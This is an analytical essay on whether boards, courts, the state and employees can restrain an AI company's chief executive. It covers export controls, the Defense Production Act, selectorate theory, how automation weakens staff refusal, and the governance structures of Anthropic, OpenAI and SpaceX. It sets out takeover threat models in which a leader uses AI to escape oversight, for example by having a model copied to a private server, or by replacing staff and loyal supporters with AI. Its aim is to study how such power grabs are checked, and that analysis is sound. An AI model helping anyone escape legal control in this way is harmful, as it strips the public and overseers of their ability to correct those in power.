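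The legal basis for treating foreigners' access to a model as an export is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question into a model and gets an answer never sees the underlying technology, so the company may not have exported anything. Even if such a rule is lawful, it does not stop a company's American staff from using its strongest model internally, which is what a defiant chief executive would most want to do.

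The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government routinely uses the act to have its own orders filled first. The act also contains much stronger, largely untested powers to make a company accept a contract and to control how it distributes its goods and services. The government might use these to demand a model without the developer's usual restrictions or, with a weaker legal basis, to order the developer to retrain it. A company that refuses risks criminal penalties. Section 705 allows the government to demand information, and the Biden administration apparently relied on it to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests.

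Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool for intervening in the economy, so officials might not interpret its limits strictly. The act lapses unless Congress renews it, and Rozenshtein gave its expiry date as September 2026. In late October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still directing money under it, though that alone does not show that the act's powers of compulsion remained in force.

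*Emergency economic powers* come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring a national emergency, the president can block transactions involving a foreign country or national, which could cut a company off from customers and investors abroad. But the emergency must come largely from outside the United States, so the act is poorly suited to a domestic dispute over who runs a company. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 might let the president close or seize data centres in an emergency. According to the Institute for Law & AI, no president has used it, and it is unclear whether courts would apply it to AI.

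*Withdrawing contracts and licences* takes less legal ingenuity. Agencies can stop buying from a company, and the Pentagon can label it a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its products. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label. Thompson observes that the label legally applies only to work under government contracts, so cloud providers could keep serving Anthropic's other customers. SpaceX is more exposed because it needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio spectrum, whereas no federal statute requires a licence to train an AI model.

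In a *receivership*, a court appoints a receiver to take over a company's property and manage it under the court's supervision. Delaware judges can appoint a receiver if a company is insolvent, or a similar officer, called a custodian, if its directors are so deadlocked that the business suffers. A receiver can change the locks and sign for the bank accounts, but would need the engineers' help to control an AI system.

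*Nationalisation* transfers ownership to the state. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. For a company worth over $1 trillion, the government would have to ask Congress for the money. A president who acted without Congress would face the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Harry Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts that seizure with the Trump administration's purchases of company shares, to which the companies formally consented, though some perhaps under duress.

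A government may want control over AI models rather than ownership of the labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests asking who has custody of the models, who may use them and who decides on their release, instead of who owns the labs. A government could take over all of that without acquiring any shares.

### Knowing, being able, being willing, acting in time

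Officials still have to use these powers. The government must know that a company's leaders are slipping out of control, be able and willing to stop them, and act in time.

Officials see much less of an AI company than its managers do, and the Biden administration's reporting rules are gone. Under an executive order of June 2026, security agencies are to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, but developers choose whether to submit an unreleased model, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. A leader with something to hide could keep the strongest system inside the company and not submit it. The government might still hear about it from its spies, an employee or a worried director, which is one reason a well-informed board is useful to the state as well as to shareholders.

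The state clearly has superior force today, but it may lack technical competence. Federal agents could occupy a data centre in an afternoon and still be unable to run the systems in it. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the former AI engineer jhallard (2026) assumes that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite any law in its way, and focuses on what happens after it decides to act.

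Companies can also deliberately make themselves harder to seize. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), recommends that an AGI company spread its data centres across several countries and use legal devices that make expropriation costly, so that investors around the world can trust it. Bostrom would still let the host government block dangerous products. A chief executive who simply wanted to be hard to remove might take the same precautions.

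Thompson and Aschenbrenner treat the state's willingness to intervene as close to automatic. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about how powerful AI will become but denies that a government takeover has to follow. Officials have reasons to hold back, because they want a strong domestic AI industry and a long fight with its best company could damage it. The company's leader may also be popular. Hobbes listed the "potent subject" among the diseases of a state, and his example was Julius Caesar, who won the affection of the state's own army and used it to make himself master of both Senate and people.

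Aschenbrenner admits that it is uncertain when the state would step in, and the history he recounts suggests it could be late. After Einstein warned the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. An American committee then spent months ignoring a British report of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort started only that December. The United States had time for these delays because a bomb took years to build. An intelligence explosion might leave officials only months, which is enough time to send an export-control letter but probably not for Congress to buy out a trillion-dollar company.

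The view is correct only if all four conditions hold at once. If a government had a 90% chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 66% chance of meeting all four. In practice the chances are linked, because officials who find out late will also act late.

### Who holds the power afterwards

If the government does step in early enough, the public may be safer, but corporate governance will not have restrained anyone. The directors might not even know about the intervention beforehand.

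State control may simply move power from company leaders to officials. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Truman, then vice president, was not told until Roosevelt had died. He warns that AGI could make coups easier by automating policing, propaganda and military work. Forethought expects a government to take over a private AGI project eventually, and to do so in haste. The Commerce Department's dealings with Anthropic hint at what that could look like. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the department imposed and lifted its controls by private letter, with no hearing, appeal or notice to customers.

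Officials and company leaders may also end up sharing the power. The chief executive would stay in place in Thompson's scenario where the company submits, and probably in Aschenbrenner's joint venture too. Officials who need the AI will want whoever can deliver it, and that may be the person the board has just dismissed. In return for protection, the chief executive could offer them priority access to the company's computers, or a model that never refuses their requests. The board would keep its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and a court might confirm the dismissal, but the executive branch would not want to enforce it. The government could also force out a leader the board wanted to keep, as in Thompson's other scenario.

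Aschenbrenner argues that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept the US government in check even though it has nuclear weapons, and he trusts that record more than any arrangement inside a company. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. But the record depends on people who can refuse, and Forethought argues in its coup report that AI could replace many of them.

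Defenders of the state have a better reply to the complaint that governance did none of the restraining. All company law depends on the threat of state enforcement, just as Hobbes's merchants could sue a debtor but needed the commonwealth to collect. The threat usually works without anyone carrying it out. When a chief executive resigns after losing a board vote, no police officer appears, and nobody concludes that the board was irrelevant. Rozenshtein likewise argues that the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic did not have to succeed in court, as long as it was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. A board whose votes the state will enforce therefore has real power over a chief executive, even though that power depends on the state.

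This is right about ordinary company law, but it covers only some of the state's tools. A judge who upholds a board's dismissal of an officer, then jails the officer for contempt, is enforcing the company's own rules. An export-control letter or a Defense Production Act order enforces what an official wants, regardless of whom the board has chosen to run the company, and it could undercut the directors as easily as help them. The state's power therefore helps a board only if officials will carry out a court's ruling against a leader they would rather keep.

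## The view that leaders depend on people who can refuse

A chief executive needs people to carry out orders, just as a judge needs officers to carry out a ruling. Someone has to run the training jobs, supply the chips, keep the power on and buy the product. People who hold the dependence view reject the pessimists' premise that enforcement ultimately comes from the state, because employees, suppliers, investors and customers can bring down a leader without a court. They expect leaders who know this to respect the limits these groups care about.

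### Hume on opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the many so easily obey the few. He reasoned that the governed always have more force than their governors, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". An emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

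Hume argued that even rule by fear depends on people accepting the ruler's authority, or assuming that others do, because a tyrant can personally harm only a few people. The same applies to a dismissed chief executive who orders an engineer to copy a model to a private server. The executive can't personally do much to the engineer, who is likely to comply only if the executive still seems to be in charge or if colleagues seem to think so. Obedience that rests on what colleagues seem to think can last for years even if everyone privately objects, then collapse quickly once they learn that the others object too.

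Hume's premise about force depends on technology. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with a passage that Arendt, a political theorist, wrote during the Vietnam War: "No government exclusively based on the means of violence has ever existed." Arendt thought that only "robot soldiers" could change this, by letting one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. The argument from opinion therefore applies only to leaders who still need other people, such as guards and engineers.

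### The supporters a leader must keep

Few leaders need everyone's support. Selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith developed with colleagues, explains whose support they do need. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader must keep. *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), a Carnegie Council transcript of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's talk about their book, puts an American president's coalition at about 35 million voters and Kim Jong-il's at seven or eight people.

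A leader does best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, because a small group is cheap to reward and its members know that many others could replace them. In the simplest version of the theory, a rival who took over would fill a coalition of size W at random from a selectorate of size S, so a supporter who defects has a W/S chance of a place in it. With ten places and twenty candidates, the chance is one half, and the leader must pay well to keep anyone. If there are ten thousand candidates instead, the chance falls to one in a thousand, and supporters will stay loyal for much less. In Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita explains that a rival can offer defectors a large payment today but cannot credibly promise to keep them on afterwards.

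Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also use the theory to explain why Wall Street banks kept paying large bonuses after taxpayers had bailed them out. The money went to senior managers and directors because they, unlike taxpayers, could depose a bank's chief executive.

If only votes count, a founder with a majority has a winning coalition of one. But the founder also needs a working coalition, the people without whom the company could not train models or keep its systems running. The dependence view is about these people. They usually have no legal right to remove the leader and can only stop working, selling or lending, but that may be enough to make the leader give way to a board that does have that right.

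### Why helping the leader may be a bad bargain

These people also have a selfish reason to refuse a leader who is trying to get beyond the law. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson asked why a ruler would reward supporters after winning. In his model, captains fight for the ruler of an island in return for a share of its income. Challengers arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and the ruler beats each one with probability p. The ruler discounts future income at a yearly rate δ.

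Suppose the captains meet at court, so that all of them hear if the ruler cheats one. A ruler who cheats keeps the whole income for now, but has no army when the next challenger arrives. Rearranging Myerson's condition gives the largest share of the income that the ruler can credibly promise to the captains:

λp / (δ + λ)

With a discount rate of 5%, an even chance in each battle and a challenger every five years, the ruler can credibly promise 40%. With a challenger every fifty years, the figure falls to about 14%. A ruler who expects no more challengers can credibly promise nothing.

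Once a leader gained a decisive capability, they would no longer need the engineers and executives who had helped them, and no court could enforce those helpers' shares and contracts. Forethought warns that such a leader could replace even loyal supporters with AI. Myerson concludes that rulers can recruit more support if they set up a court that could remove them from power, and a chief executive might keep a strong board for the same reason.

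This reasoning assumes that the helpers see what is coming. An engineer who takes the money in advance, trusts the leader or never learns of the plan has no such reason to refuse. In Myerson's account, rulers are weakest when their captains cannot talk to each other, because no captain can tell whether the ruler is cheating the others. But a chief executive who splits staff into isolated teams, perhaps for good security reasons, also makes it harder for them to resist together.

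### How people know when to refuse

A thousand engineers who refuse together may stop the company, but one who refuses alone gets fired, so each wants to know what the others will do. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem of this kind. People hold a ruler to a limit if they agree on where it lies and expect each other to react when the ruler crosses it. The limit is then self-enforcing, meaning that the affected parties can make it effective with little or no help from a court.

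Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, build a general account of law on this idea. Their model has one seller, two buyers and no police. If each buyer pays $10 for goods that cost $6 to make, the seller earns $4 from each. Cheating one buyer saves the seller $6. If only that buyer stays away next time, the seller loses $4 and is still $2 ahead. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses $8, which is more than the cheating saved.

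The buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, and neither knows what the other thinks. Hadfield and Weingast propose an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. The institution punishes nobody itself, but both buyers can act on its announcement and expect the other to do the same. A boycott also hurts the buyers, but they go through with it because continuing to buy would show everyone that the threat was empty. The scheme works only if the rules are public, stable and general enough for each buyer to expect some benefit from them.

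Officials inside a government face a similar problem. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn 2013) models administrators whom a ruler orders to break the law. Each chooses how hard to work at carrying out the order and risks punishment if the ruler later falls. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police officers within two years of its 1974 return to democracy, but in Argentina and Chile, many convictions came more than twenty years after the dictatorships ended.

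The administrators' effort affects whether the ruler falls, so the risk to each of them depends on what the others do. If they all work hard, the ruler will probably survive and none of them will be punished for it, but anyone who works hard while the others do little takes a real risk. Either pattern can sustain itself, and a well-known law can lead administrators to do little. A ruler who foresees this may prefer a legal policy that they will carry out well to an illegal one that they will carry out badly.

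For a company, this means expectations can weaken the check before the technology does. Engineers who help a dismissed chief executive could lose their jobs, and perhaps face a contempt charge, if the board wins. If they believed the executive would soon be out of the courts' reach, they might see no risk and comply, even if they were wrong.

### A board vote without the police

On the coordination account, a charter and a board vote have some of their effect before any judge gets involved. Suppose a board writes to a bank, a cloud provider and two hundred engineers that it has dismissed the chief executive, and the chief executive writes to them that it has not. None of them can settle the matter alone, and none wants to back the loser. Because the charter is public and gives the board the power to appoint and remove officers, each recipient can guess that the others will follow the board,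 and so has a reason to follow it too.

A court can help here even if nobody can enforce its orders. Suppose the chief executive claims that the directors never properly called the meeting. The staff may then split, because it is no longer clear from the charter whom they should obey. A ruling from the Court of Chancery would give them a single answer to follow. The court would serve as Hadfield and Weingast's classifying institution, and the punishment would come from people who stopped cooperating with the executive.

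In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin, the German capital, and declared a new government. German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, describes how ministry officials stayed loyal to the lawful government and trade unions called a general strike. By March 15 the city had no working transport, electricity, gas or water. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to pay the plotters, and on March 17 they gave up.

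The plotters had soldiers, but people brought them down within days by refusing to work for them. But coordinating that refusal was easy, because nearly everyone knew which government was lawful. The plotters also needed cash and electricity immediately. A company with enough cash for a year and its own generators could wait much longer for the refusers to give up.

### The arithmetic of refusal

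Suppose a leader needs any m of n key people. If r refuse, n − r are left, and the leader is blocked once n − r is smaller than m. Blocking the leader therefore takes at least n − m + 1 refusals. If the leader needs 60 of 100 key people, it takes 41 refusals. If the leader needs only 10, it takes 91.

Automation lowers m because AI does work that the leader used to need people for. In the last column below, each of the 100 people is assumed to decide separately, with an even chance of refusing.

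| People the leader needs, out of 100 | Refusals that block the leader | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | 97% |
| 50 | 51 | 46% |
| 40 | 61 | 2% |
| 10 | 91 | practically zero |

The chance falls sharply within a fairly narrow range. A company could automate much of its work with no visible change in its staff's ability to resist, then lose most of that check over the next few rounds of automation. The percentages are not forecasts, because real people do not decide independently. Staff who coordinate well could still produce 61 refusals, but 91 would require near-unanimity, and the leader could prevent that by winning over just ten people. At m = 0, no number of staff refusals is enough unless the AI systems themselves refuse.

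Dismissing people has a more mixed effect than automating their work. If the company shrinks to ten key people and the leader needs six, five refusals are enough to block the leader, and five colleagues can easily reach an agreement. But the leader has chosen those ten and can afford to pay them extremely well. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say every leader wants a small coalition of this kind.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that money doesn't easily free a leader from needing willing people today, because workers have particular skills and object to certain tasks. With AI, a rich leader could turn money into labour by buying more computing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to states, which have historically relied on citizens for work, taxes and soldiers. A state that needs no taxes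 has less reason to listen to its citizens, and can spend its wealth on keeping elites and the army loyal. An AI company with huge revenue and few staff could likewise buy the loyalty of the handful of people it still needed.

### When refusal helps the leader

The people who can refuse may not side with the board. A public rule helps them coordinate only if enough of them want it followed. OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to bring back a chief executive whom the board had lawfully dismissed. Even a clear charter would not have prevented this, because the employees knew the board had the authority and wanted a different result.

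Employees who own shares may be unwilling to refuse a leader. If they think the leader's removal would halve the value of their stock, they have a direct interest in preventing it, and the leader can strengthen that interest by giving them more stock. A ruler can likewise divide opponents by abusing one group and sharing the proceeds with another. Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, tested whether non-binding messages help people resist an abusive leader together. In later experiments where people played such a game repeatedly, repetition alone did little to deter the leader. Resistance depended heavily on whether the player who stood to gain from the abuse announced an intention to oppose it. In an AI company, that player would be the employee with valuable shares.

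Refusal is also weaker when leaders can replace the people who refuse, whether with machines or with other people. A leader who can hire from rivals or promote ambitious juniors can survive many resignations. In Myerson's model, a ruler who could replace captains at no cost would have no reason to pay any of them. Some leaders will also use force against people who refuse. Arendt thought violence usually weakened a government in the long run, but she also wrote that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" against an enemy such as Stalin.

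### New dependence on chips and power

Defenders of the dependence view reply that automation shifts a leader's dependence to other people, because AI that replaces engineers still needs chips, electricity, cooling and buildings. The refusal formula treats key people as interchangeable, but a power engineer cannot replace a chip designer, so each essential group is a separate check on the leader. Suppose the leader needs only 10 of 100 software engineers but 15 of the 20 technicians who keep a data centre running. Six technicians could then halt the work by refusing to do their jobs, while it would take 91 software engineers to do the same.

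How quickly a refusal takes effect depends on what the refusers supply. A data centre that loses electricity stops at once, except for what its own generators can run. If a chipmaker stopped deliveries, the company's growth would be limited, but its existing systems would keep running because installed chips work for years. That might not matter to a leader who needed only another six months. Losing customers would take effect more slowly than losing power but sooner than losing chip deliveries, since a company with large reserves can survive for a while without revenue.

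Suppliers may also be less willing to refuse than employees. In the Hannah Arendt Center's essay, Roger Berkowitz accepts that people must build, program and maintain military drones, so no tyrant is fully independent. But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers who have to arrest or kill dissenters. A technician at a power company may not know what the AI is using the electricity for.

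A few executives at an AI company's suppliers would usually decide whether to cut it off. Their small number makes coordination easier, but it also means the leader has fewer people to win over with a large order or a share of the profits. Hadshar sees some hope in AI tools that could help large numbers of people coordinate quickly, but notes that the same tools would help people planning a coup. Suppliers could automate as well, and a power station or chip factory that ran without staff would leave fewer people able to refuse.

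## The view that rules can be designed to hold

Automation weakens any check that depends on whose cooperation a leader happens to need. Supporters of designed rules would specify in advance whose cooperation the leader must have, in the company's charter, its agreements with governments or the AI itself. They can accept that an ordinary board would lose to a chief executive who already commanded a decisive capability, but they reject the pessimists' earlier premise that the chief executive would come to command it personally. Founders, investors and governments choose a company's rules years ahead, while the courts still work, and could choose rules that prevent any one person from controlling the technology.

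Lawyers have tried to design rules that would hold where courts were weak, as in the company law that two American professors helped draft for Russia in the 1990s. The AI companies' attempts are more recent, and most have changed in the past two years.

### Bostrom's widely owned company

Bostrom starts with existing rules. In his Open Global Investment model, one or more listed companies develop AGI, investors and governments around the world buy the shares, and the host government sets safety rules. He thinks property law may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI, because its norms and courts are well established. A company's charter could also require the board to meet more often than usual and give it its own resources for oversight.

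Wide ownership would give powerful people a personal reason to defend the company's rules. Bostrom mainly worries about governments seizing the company, but a chief executive who ignored the board would be taking control from the same owners. Sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and politicians with shares would then have a shared grievance and a fairly clear rule to cite, which is roughly what Weingast thought people needed to resist together.

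The arrangement also lets either the company or its host government veto a dangerous product. The government can forbid the product even if the directors want to go ahead, and it could halt work on more advanced models until the company met the government's safety standards. The government's veto matters most when a chief executive has captured the board, though the government can block only what it knows about.

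A few people can control a company's votes even when its shares are widely held. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with one, ten and a thousand votes each, and founders may hold the thousand-vote class. A founder with 0.1% of the company in thousand-vote shares would have just over half the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. Bostrom calls his numbers illustrative and would prefer votes to be widely held. Even then, a few fund managers would probably cast many of them. Bostrom cites research finding that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies.

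Bostrom also claims that if the AGI company were a public benefit corporation, other governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting its mission. This is only partly true, because section 367 of Delaware's corporation law gives the right to sue only to shareholders with a large enough stake. That section doesn't let a government sue merely because it is a government or because the company's AI has harmed its citizens. The government would have to buy stock first, which Bostrom wants governments to do anyway, and it could easily afford the $2 million threshold for a listed company.

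Winning would be much harder than getting into court, because the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision. A foreign government that won would also need American officials to enforce the judgment against what might be America's most valuable company. Bostrom also suggests placing some data centres abroad, where foreign governments could seize them without going through an American court.

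Fast AI progress is a bigger problem for the model. Bostrom expects that regulation would then fall behind and more would depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions. He suggests that the government could put its own representatives inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously. He intends the model for the period before full superintelligence, and thinks governance may need fundamental changes after that.

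### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

No AI company has yet adopted Bostrom's full model, but several have experimented with rules about who can remove their leaders. Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that public benefit status lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone else for doing so. It therefore created a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, to choose most of the board.

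Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes three special kinds of share, none of which carries a claim on profits.

- *Class T* belongs to the trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- *Class F* is a single share belonging to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
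- *Class E* goes to employees other than the co-founders and votes only on certain limited matters.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three, though one of the trust's seats requires extra approval. The trust's four directors could therefore dismiss Dario Amodei even if every founder objected, and the founders could not use their ordinary majority to vote those four out.

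*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, based on the filing, that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a dangerous project would have to persuade their directors or replace them. They may at least get some warning. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), found that the charter in force shortly before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

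The trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, as a member of that committee. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent but exempts companies with a controlling holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The notice gives management time to lobby but no power to veto an appointment.

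An empty seat can also leave the trust without a majority on the board. In early October 2026, loops counted only three trust-elected directors on a board of six, with the chief executive entitled to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably be conflicted in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion would still fail unless someone else could break the tie in its favour.

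The founders' share is secure against dilution. The underwriters had bought another 147 million shares by the time Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed, but the founders still held 50.1% of the vote. Dario Amodei cannot direct that vote alone, however. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

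### Who can overrule the trust

People outside Anthropic have argued for years about whether anyone can overrule the trustees. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who helped design the trust, described an early version in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Under that design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time. This was meant to let shareholders correct mistakes in an untested institution while its power was still growing.

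In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman raised the possibility that shareholders could overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and objected that outsiders could not tell how easy this would be. Another post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes voting thresholds from an older charter, including a threshold of 85% of the general voting power, not counting the trust's share. It also suggests that Anthropic's public description of the shareholders' powers might refer to the trust agreement rather than the charter.

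By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The prospectus then introduced the employees' share class. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The prospectus's summary is consistent with this but much vaguer, mentioning only the "limited matters" on which employees vote. If Mowshowitz is right, neither the founders alone nor outside investors can overrule the trust, but a chief executive with the support of the other founders and the staff can.

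Giving employees a vote would write into the charter something like the power that OpenAI's employees improvised in 2023. It might protect the company from trustees who had lost their judgement. But managers decide whom the company hires and fires, so the chief executive has a good deal of influence over the people whose votes could save his or her job. Automation would make this worse by shrinking the workforce to the people management most wanted to keep.

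Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders leave, though it looks to him like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. KSL reports that the board will also split at that point into three groups with staggered three-year terms. The staggered terms would make it harder for outside shareholders to take over the company, but also harder for them to replace directors who were failing to supervise management.

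### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, so state attorneys general, who supervise charities, had a say in its October 2025 restructuring. Under the new structure, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive. On paper, the Foundation is in a stronger position than the Anthropic trust because no one else appoints directors.

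The weakness is that the Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, and when the restructuring took effect nearly all of them, including Altman, sat on the board of the business as well. If the directors of the business had failed to restrain him, the people entitled to replace them would have been mostly the same directors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained several promises from OpenAI in a memorandum of understanding. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety and security committee keeps the power to require safeguards, including halting a model's release. Its chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the board of the business.

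The power to halt a release is valuable because the committee can use it without dismissing anyone or proving that a director broke the law. But like the bylaw Altman proposed in 2015, it does not cover a system the company keeps for internal use.

Enforcement depends heavily on the attorneys general. In California, the attorney general, a charity's directors and officers, and certain people with a specific legal interest can sue over a breach of the charity's purposes, but members of the public who merely stand to benefit usually cannot. *Musk v. OpenAI* tested whether a founding donor could sue. Musk had given tens of millions of dollars and wanted to hold the organisation to its original mission. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case proceeded, because it was too uncertain whether his gifts and the founders' emails had created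 a charitable trust.

That order showed how much a donor's ability to enforce a mission depends on the wording of the gift, though it did not decide the merits. A donor who wants that right should get it in writing before giving the money. Anyone without it has to persuade an elected official to act against one of the most valuable companies in the official's state.

### SpaceX and the removal of Elon Musk

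SpaceX has no comparable guardian. Under its rules, only the holders of its supervoting shares can remove Musk, and he controls most of those votes. An independent director who thought Musk had become dangerous could investigate, object and resign, but could not assemble a board majority to dismiss him.

Texas law and SpaceX's bylaws also make it harder for shareholders to sue. In 2025 Texas allowed listed companies to require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set as high as 3% of the stock, before bringing a derivative suit, and SpaceX requires the full 3%. The same law strengthened the presumption that directors acted properly. SpaceX also requires shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration, whereas Delaware does not let its companies prevent shareholders from bringing claims about internal affairs in its courts.

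In a crisis, arbitration would weaken the kind of coordination Hadfield and Weingast describe, even if the arbitrators were perfectly fair. That coordination depends on a public ruling, and a private hearing between Musk and one shareholder would give employees, banks and suppliers much less to act on.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can replace those people | Who can change the arrangement |
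|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board on which the trust elects four of seven directors | The trust for its four; in effect the founders for the other three | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| OpenAI | The directors of the business | The Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | The Foundation and the business, under the attorneys general's supervision |
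| SpaceX | In effect, only Musk | Musk | Musk, within the limits of Texas law |

SpaceX's arrangement is the easiest of the three to understand and the least useful for restraining its leader. Musk would not need a decisive capability to overcome his board, because the board has no right it could use to stop him. The main restraint would be the government's powers, such as its control of launch licences.

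### Whether mission guardians can be trusted

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation are mission guardians, bodies with power over a company but no duty to maximise investors' returns. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts this is a sound way to run a company. A guardian with no money at stake may be careless or wrong, and investors will want some protection against it.

In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported the paper's view that Anthropic had the better model, though it had not solved the tension between mission and profit. Anthropic's investors could end the trust by a supermajority vote, but OpenAI's investors could not do the same to the Foundation. Fried and Stein-Perlman therefore disagreed about much the same clause. Fried valued it as protection against a bad guardian, while Stein-Perlman feared it would make a good one powerless.

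Both views have a point, and the choice between them depends on which failure would be harder to undo. If a trust wrongly dismissed a good chief executive, the company would lose money and perhaps its technical lead. If shareholders abolished a trust that was about to dismiss a dangerous chief executive, who then gained a decisive capability, there might be no later chance to remove that person. This favours a high threshold for abolishing the trust and a delay long enough for the courts and the public to find out what is happening.

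*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) considers a slower kind of failure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined "amoral drift" for the way profit-minded investors can displace a company's social aims. The article warns that the unusual structures at OpenAI and Anthropic may not withstand that pressure, since both companies need enormous sums of money and scarce talent. The body meant to protect a company's mission may get used to approving what the business needs without ever losing a formal vote.

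Anthropic's finances suggest how strong the pressure could be. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. Amazon and Google, two of its largest outside shareholders, held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering, but their shares do not vote on general matters. Companies that supply its chips and computing, however, have contracts that determine when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner points out that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

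A director who proposed to pause the company's best model would have to consider those payments. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, therefore advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release still holds when the company misses a revenue target. The same test would serve the public, because directors who have never used a power when it was expensive may not be ready to use it against a chief executive who resists.

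Drift mostly threatens the mission, and a company can abandon its mission while its board keeps firm control of the chief executive. The two problems combine when the person the board may need to remove is also the source of the profits.

### Locks that need several keys

A board can have legal authority without practical control of the machines, and a dismissed chief executive can exploit that gap. Some designers would close it by requiring several people to authorise critical actions, such as copying a model, changing its goals or starting a very large training run. Banks and armies have long used such rules. Bostrom briefly imagines a version for AI hardware, in which a set number of keyholders could disable the hardware remotely if certain conditions arose.

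If a training run needs approval from five of seven keyholders, any three can stop it by refusing. Automation weakens a staff revolt because the leader needs fewer people, but a lock that can't be bypassed would still require five keyholders to approve, even if AI did all the engineering.

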